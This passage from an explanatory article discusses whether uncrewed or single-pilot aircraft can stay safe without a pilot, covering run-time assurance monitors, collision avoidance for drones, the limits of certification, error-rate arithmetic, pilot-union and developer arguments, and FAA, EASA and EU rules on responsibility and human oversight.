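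An air traffic controller also handles ten or more aircraft, but each has a crew who can turn away from a storm while the controller is busy. A supervisor of uncrewed aircraft has no such help. The supervisor's job is also dull between sudden rushes of work, and Rutten and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how this pattern affects ground operators. The experiments on people who monitor reliable automation give little reason for optimism.

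One supervisor is therefore a reasonable check on decisions that can wait, such as which airport to use after a closure. Any danger that needs a response within a minute or two has to be handled on board.

### Run-time assurance: a simple monitor with a way out

An on-board computer could refuse commands itself. Engineers use the term *run-time assurance* for an arrangement in which a simple program checks a complicated one while the aircraft is flying. The simple program holds a definition of safe flight, such as the lowest safe height over each piece of ground, and a fallback manoeuvre that engineers have tested exhaustively or verified mathematically. Several times a second, it does the following:

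1. It takes the latest command, whether that came from the ground or from the aircraft's own software.
2. It predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. It calculates whether the fallback, started from there, would still keep the aircraft within the safe limits.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it blocks the command and flies the fallback at once.

The monitor starts with an aircraft that has an escape route and allows it to move only to positions from which it still has one. As long as the monitor's data and predictions are right, the aircraft will always have an escape route, so the monitor doesn't have to judge whether a command is sensible.

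Suppose a ground computer mistakenly tells an uncrewed cargo aircraft to descend to 3,000 feet over a ridge where the lowest safe height is 5,000. The aircraft descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the monitor takes one second to react and the aircraft takes four more to level off, the aircraft loses about 75 feet, 25 before the monitor reacts and 50 while leveling off. The monitor can therefore let the descent continue to about 5,075 feet, plus a margin. A remote pilot who took ten seconds to react would have to start reacting 225 feet higher.

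Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighters away from the ground, works on much the same principle. TSAFE, the simple program in NASA's design for automated airspace, is a similar system on the ground. Unlike a ground system, a monitor on board still works when the link fails. It would also block a dangerous command from an intruder who had broken into the link.

One of the method's two main weaknesses is that the monitor protects only against dangers included in its definition of safety. Terrain is easy to define because it doesn't move. A storm is harder because the designers must decide how close is too close, and a smell of burning or a passenger with chest pains is harder still.

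The other weakness is that the fallback is safe only if the surrounding traffic leaves room for it. A car can usually pull over and stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and the cargo aircraft that levels off at 5,075 feet may then be in another aircraft's path. The fail-safe clearances that NATS teaches its trainees are therefore even more useful here, because they let a monitor refuse any command without causing a conflict.

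### Collision avoidance without a pilot

Developers have already built a monitor that guards uncrewed aircraft against one danger, mid-air collision. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, has versions for these aircraft that choose from a different set of manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues explain that many uncrewed aircraft can't climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so the system orders slower climbs and descents. To compensate, it can also order a turn, stated in degrees per second, either alone or with a climb or descent.

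The turn helps because it can move an aircraft much farther from its original path than a climb can in the same time. In 20 seconds, an aircraft climbing at 500 feet a minute gains about 170 feet. An aircraft flying at 100 knots and turning at 3 degrees a second changes heading by 60 degrees in that time and ends up about 1,600 feet to the side of its original path. Researchers have also tried ordering drones to speed up or slow down, but found that this helped little so close to a collision.

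An aircraft that follows a TCAS order automatically doesn't need the five seconds that TCAS allows for a pilot to react. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft moves 125 feet in that time. A remote pilot following the order by hand would need those five seconds plus the link delay.

Detecting the other aircraft is the harder part. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, so a drone needs radar or cameras to find them. Most larger aircraft broadcast a satellite-derived position, which is more precise than TCAS can measure. But ACAS X is allowed to use that position to avoid a collision only after checking it by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder, so a false satellite signal alone can't mislead the system. This is a good model for any monitor that takes data from outside.

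### Relying on certification alone

The remaining option is to have no check in flight. A bad command would then go unstopped, so safety would depend on the tests and analysis that regulators require before a system enters service.

Certification is a useful check, since passengers already trust their lives to engines and wings that no pilot can check in flight. Software is harder to certify because it can do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong, as it did on Qantas 72.

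Test flights alone cannot show that a system that needs no pilot's consent is safe enough. Airliners have a mid-air collision about once in every 650 million flight hours, Katz and colleagues report, and the world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year. At that rate, all the world's jets together would average one collision in nearly nine years.

Drone trials are far too small to show that an airliner would be safe without a pilot. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that an FAA test programme logged more than 48,000 flights beyond the operator's sight. Even if none of them had ended in an accident, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the accident rate was below about one in 16,000 flights. Small drones don't have to be as safe as airliners, but airlines operate very roughly 100,000 flights a day, and at that rate they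 would have about six accidents daily.

People can still learn from such a system's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time* oversight, which stops a single bad output, from *systemic* oversight, which uses people's review of many outputs to redesign the system. Certifying an aircraft and then monitoring the fleet is systemic oversight. It can protect later flights but not the one that revealed the fault, and every aircraft with the same software has the same fault until somebody finds it, which took two crashes in the case of the 737 MAX.

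### An illustrative comparison

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how good a replacement for the pilot would have to be. Suppose that ten instructions in a million are unsafe, and that a pilot notices 80 per cent of them and has time to act on 90 per cent of those.

- Unsafe instructions the pilot stops: 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2
- Unsafe instructions that get through: 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 in a million

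If the pilot is removed and not replaced, the source of the instructions must cut its unsafe instructions from 10 to 2.8 per million, a factor of 3.6, to keep the aircraft as safe as before. Alternatively, a monitor can stop 72 per cent of the unsafe instructions, with no change to the source. If the source also halves its errors to five per million, the monitor needs to stop only 44 per cent.

This assumes that the monitor can catch any kind of error. If some unsafe commands come from faulty data, such as a wrong height from a transponder, and the monitor checks them against the same data, it will approve them. It then has to catch more of the other unsafe commands to compensate.

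| Unsafe commands caused by data the monitor shares | Share of the others that the monitor must stop |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 28% | 100% |
| 40% | Impossible |

In the last row, four unsafe commands in a million get through even if the monitor catches all the others, compared with 2.8 for the pilot. A monitor that stops 72 per cent of the other six lets through 5.7 in total, about twice as many as the pilot. Once shared data cause more than 28 per cent of the errors, improving the monitor's logic can't make it match the pilot. The monitor needs a second source of data, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height directly.

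Pilots can share faulty data too, as the A320's crew did over Paris when they used the controller's wrong pressure setting. But a pilot can look out of a window and has a general sense of what looks wrong, both of which a monitor often lacks.

Two other effects change the total danger in opposite directions. Needless refusals raise it. If a monitor wrongly rejects one safe command in a thousand, it makes about 1,000 needless refusals per million commands, compared with about seven useful ones. If one in a thousand needless refusals then endangers an aircraft, the total rises from 2.8 to 3.8 cases of danger per million commands.

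The second is that pilots also make mistakes, such as mishearing headings and entering wrong altitudes, which direct machine control would remove. If pilots turn three safe instructions in a million into dangerous ones, the total with a pilot is 5.8 in a million, and the source has to be only 1.7 times less error-prone instead of 3.6.

Nobody has measured most of these rates. Radio recordings would show how often pilots say "unable", and investigators could judge how many of those refusals were right. It would be much harder to count the unsafe instructions that pilots accepted without an accident.

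### The pilots' case and the developers' case

Jason Ambrosi, then president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest airline pilots' union, points to accidents that crews prevented. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, Ambrosi (2024) cites a FedEx Boeing 767 whose pilots avoided a Southwest 737 in dense fog at Austin in 2023, and Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which landed safely after losing a door plug in flight in 2024. Both are good examples of people coping with events that no instruction had anticipated. They don't show how often crews fail in similar circumstances, and Air France 447 crashed with three qualified pilots on board.

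His survey figures are weaker evidence. In ALPA's poll, nearly 80 per cent of American adults said remotely operated aircraft would make them feel less safe. That matters to an airline selling tickets, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft would be less safe.

Accident records are better evidence for having a second pilot. Rutten and colleagues quote American figures for 1980 to 1989, when charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 people died, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. Sudden medical collapse is rare, but lesser impairment seems to be common. In a survey with 6,300 responses, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. Much of that was probably tiredness, and pilots who had noticed an impaired colleague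 may have been more likely to respond.

The international pilots' federation IFALPA told ICAO that automation should support two pilots and can't make up for removing one. ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) argues that pressure to remove a pilot continues, because EASA has moved its work to "smart cockpits" without abandoning the idea.

Developers can reply that the charter pilots of the 1980s had no emergency autoland, which might have saved many of those passengers. Systems that make emergency descents or respond to collision advisories automatically are already in service. The human record against which automation is compared is mixed, since crews often fly collision advisories incorrectly. Pilots already fly some small business jets alone, though regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft.

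Airbus has studied reduced crews, but in public it makes a more modest case for systems that detect drowsiness, simplify the cockpit and help with failures. After EASA's study, it said that pilots would remain "at the heart of operations". Ambrosi thinks manufacturers want to save money. Rutten and colleagues doubt that letting one pilot rest during the cruise would save money unless regulators also allowed longer working days, and they found no sign that regulators would.

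The pilots have the stronger argument about today's airliners. Their case is weaker against a future aircraft that can land itself from any point in the flight, though it's hard to say how close that is. The researchers repeatedly write that manufacturers didn't give them enough detail about the new systems to estimate how well they would work. The manufacturers could strengthen their case considerably by publishing test results, including false alarms and missed incapacitations.

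### Who is responsible when nobody is on board

Under ICAO's rules, a remotely piloted aircraft has a remote pilot in command, who has the same legal responsibility for the safe conduct of the flight as a captain on board. ICAO distinguishes these aircraft from *autonomous* ones, which do not allow a pilot to intervene, and its guidance has envisaged only remotely piloted aircraft joining ordinary international traffic.

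The United States began the same way. Under part 107 of the federal rules, a certified remote pilot in command is the final authority over a small drone and may break a rule in an emergency. The pilot or an observer normally has to keep the drone in sight. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly out of sight.

The FAA's proposed part 108 would replace many of those waivers with general rules. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would limit flights to 400 feet above the ground, from sites with controlled access and in areas the agency has approved. The drones could not carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four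 days before its deadline. Right of way was still in dispute.

According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, the proposed part 108 would also move responsibility from the remote pilot, who bears it under part 107, to the organisation that runs the drones. That responsibility would include maintenance, safety management and technical safeguards. This makes sense when software flies the route and no individual chose the turn that went wrong. A company can also afford to fix a bad design, which a pilot can't.

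Section 91.3 gives a crewed aircraft one identifiable person who must judge each command and answer for that judgement. If an organisation is responsible instead, it can't say "unable" with 30 seconds to go. The law can punish it after an accident, yet nobody may have had the duty to refuse a particular command. That gap is tolerable at 400 feet with no passengers, but it would not be in an airliner. Regulators could require an onboard monitor that refuses commands and a named person who decides which ones it must refuse.

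In Europe, EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI works together with one. EASA (2026) has now proposed guidance for Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. Direct machine control of an uncrewed aircraft would presumably fall under Level 3. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, how much evidence EASA will demand also depends on the harm a failure could cause.

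The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it applies to aviation indirectly. *Article 108* (2024) requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, which is a looser duty than applying them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, extended this duty to more parts of the aviation regulation from 27 July 2026 and left the existing aviation authorities in charge. EASA has proposed detailed specifications to carry out this duty, and a second proposal is to connect them to the existing aviation rules.

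EASA will therefore have to decide what human oversight means for an aircraft with nobody on board and perhaps nobody watching. A stop button on the ground would do little for an aircraft that had lost its link or was 20 seconds from hitting a mountain, though it would be the easiest answer to write into a rule.
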